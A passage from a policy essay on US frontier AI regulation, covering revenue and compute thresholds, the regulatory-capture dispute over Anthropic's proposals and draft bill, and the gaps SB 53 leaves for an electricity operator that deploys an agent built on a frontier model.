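| Large | $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Also a published framework, a yearly independent audit and registration |
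| Very large | $5 billion and $10 billion on the same measures | Also continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

Only about five companies would have been in the top tier. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model would have no duties under any of the three. Brookings reports remaining worries that companies may arrange their business to stay just below a threshold and that investors may come to expect compliance even from firms the law exempts. Thresholds also carry a safety risk because smaller developers may eventually pose catastrophic risks, as California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53. Cheaper training would make that happen sooner.

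David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the legislation that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined in November "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to serve its own interests. Amodei wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a government power to block risky training and a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. The best argument for making these compulsory is that a legal duty imposes the same delay on every company, so complying doesn't put any of them at a competitive disadvantage.

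The suspicion has some basis. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is now. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the bill, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. By contrast, the power to block training that Amodei proposed a month later would strengthen regulation.

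But that draft is a better example of capture than the plan Sacks attacked, because a weak national law would protect the leading companies from stricter laws. Rules that fall mainly on the five largest developers are unlikely to help one of them exclude small rivals. Support for compulsory testing also extends well beyond the industry. In September a coalition including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies urged the Senate to require independent audits and to have the government, "not AI companies", set the standards (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The practical safeguard against capture is to let companies give evidence about the rules but not choose their own standards or assessors.

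### What an operator still has to find out

Suppose the electricity company replaces its switching adviser with an agent built on a frontier model. The developer has tested whether the model can help make weapons or escape control, but nobody has tested whether it plans safe switching on the northern network. None of the laws in force requires the developer to test that.

SB 53 mostly regulates model development. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* contrasts it with the Colorado AI Act, which addressed how organisations deploy high-risk systems. The Colorado law mainly covered decisions such as hiring and lending. A bad plan that blacks out a city for six hours would normally fall far short of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so the developer's framework need not discuss it.

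The company may also train the model further on its own records and connect it to the control room. This does not make the company a frontier developer under SB 53, because it has not itself used 10²⁶ operations. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on the original developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation, which an electricity company would almost never do. The developer's tests therefore cover the model without the company's changes, and no frontier law requires anyone to repeat them on the modified model.

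EU law requires the developer of a general-purpose model to provide documentation on the model's capabilities and limits to businesses that build it into their own systems. From December 2027, a company that builds an agent on such a model would also have to assess the agent if the agent counts as a safety component. In California, the company would have only the developer's public transparency report, possibly with the security details redacted, and any further information it could negotiate.

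Schwab and colleagues found that, outside the EU, duties usually fall on the businesses that buy or use a model, under laws written before general-purpose AI existed. An operator can be responsible for a system it has no right to inspect. The most useful addition to a frontier law would be to require developers to give infrastructure operators the relevant test results in confidence, and to warn them before changing a model or its safeguards. SB 53 requires a new public report when a developer substantially modifies a model, but a smaller update may need no report, even if it makes an agent misread a work permit.
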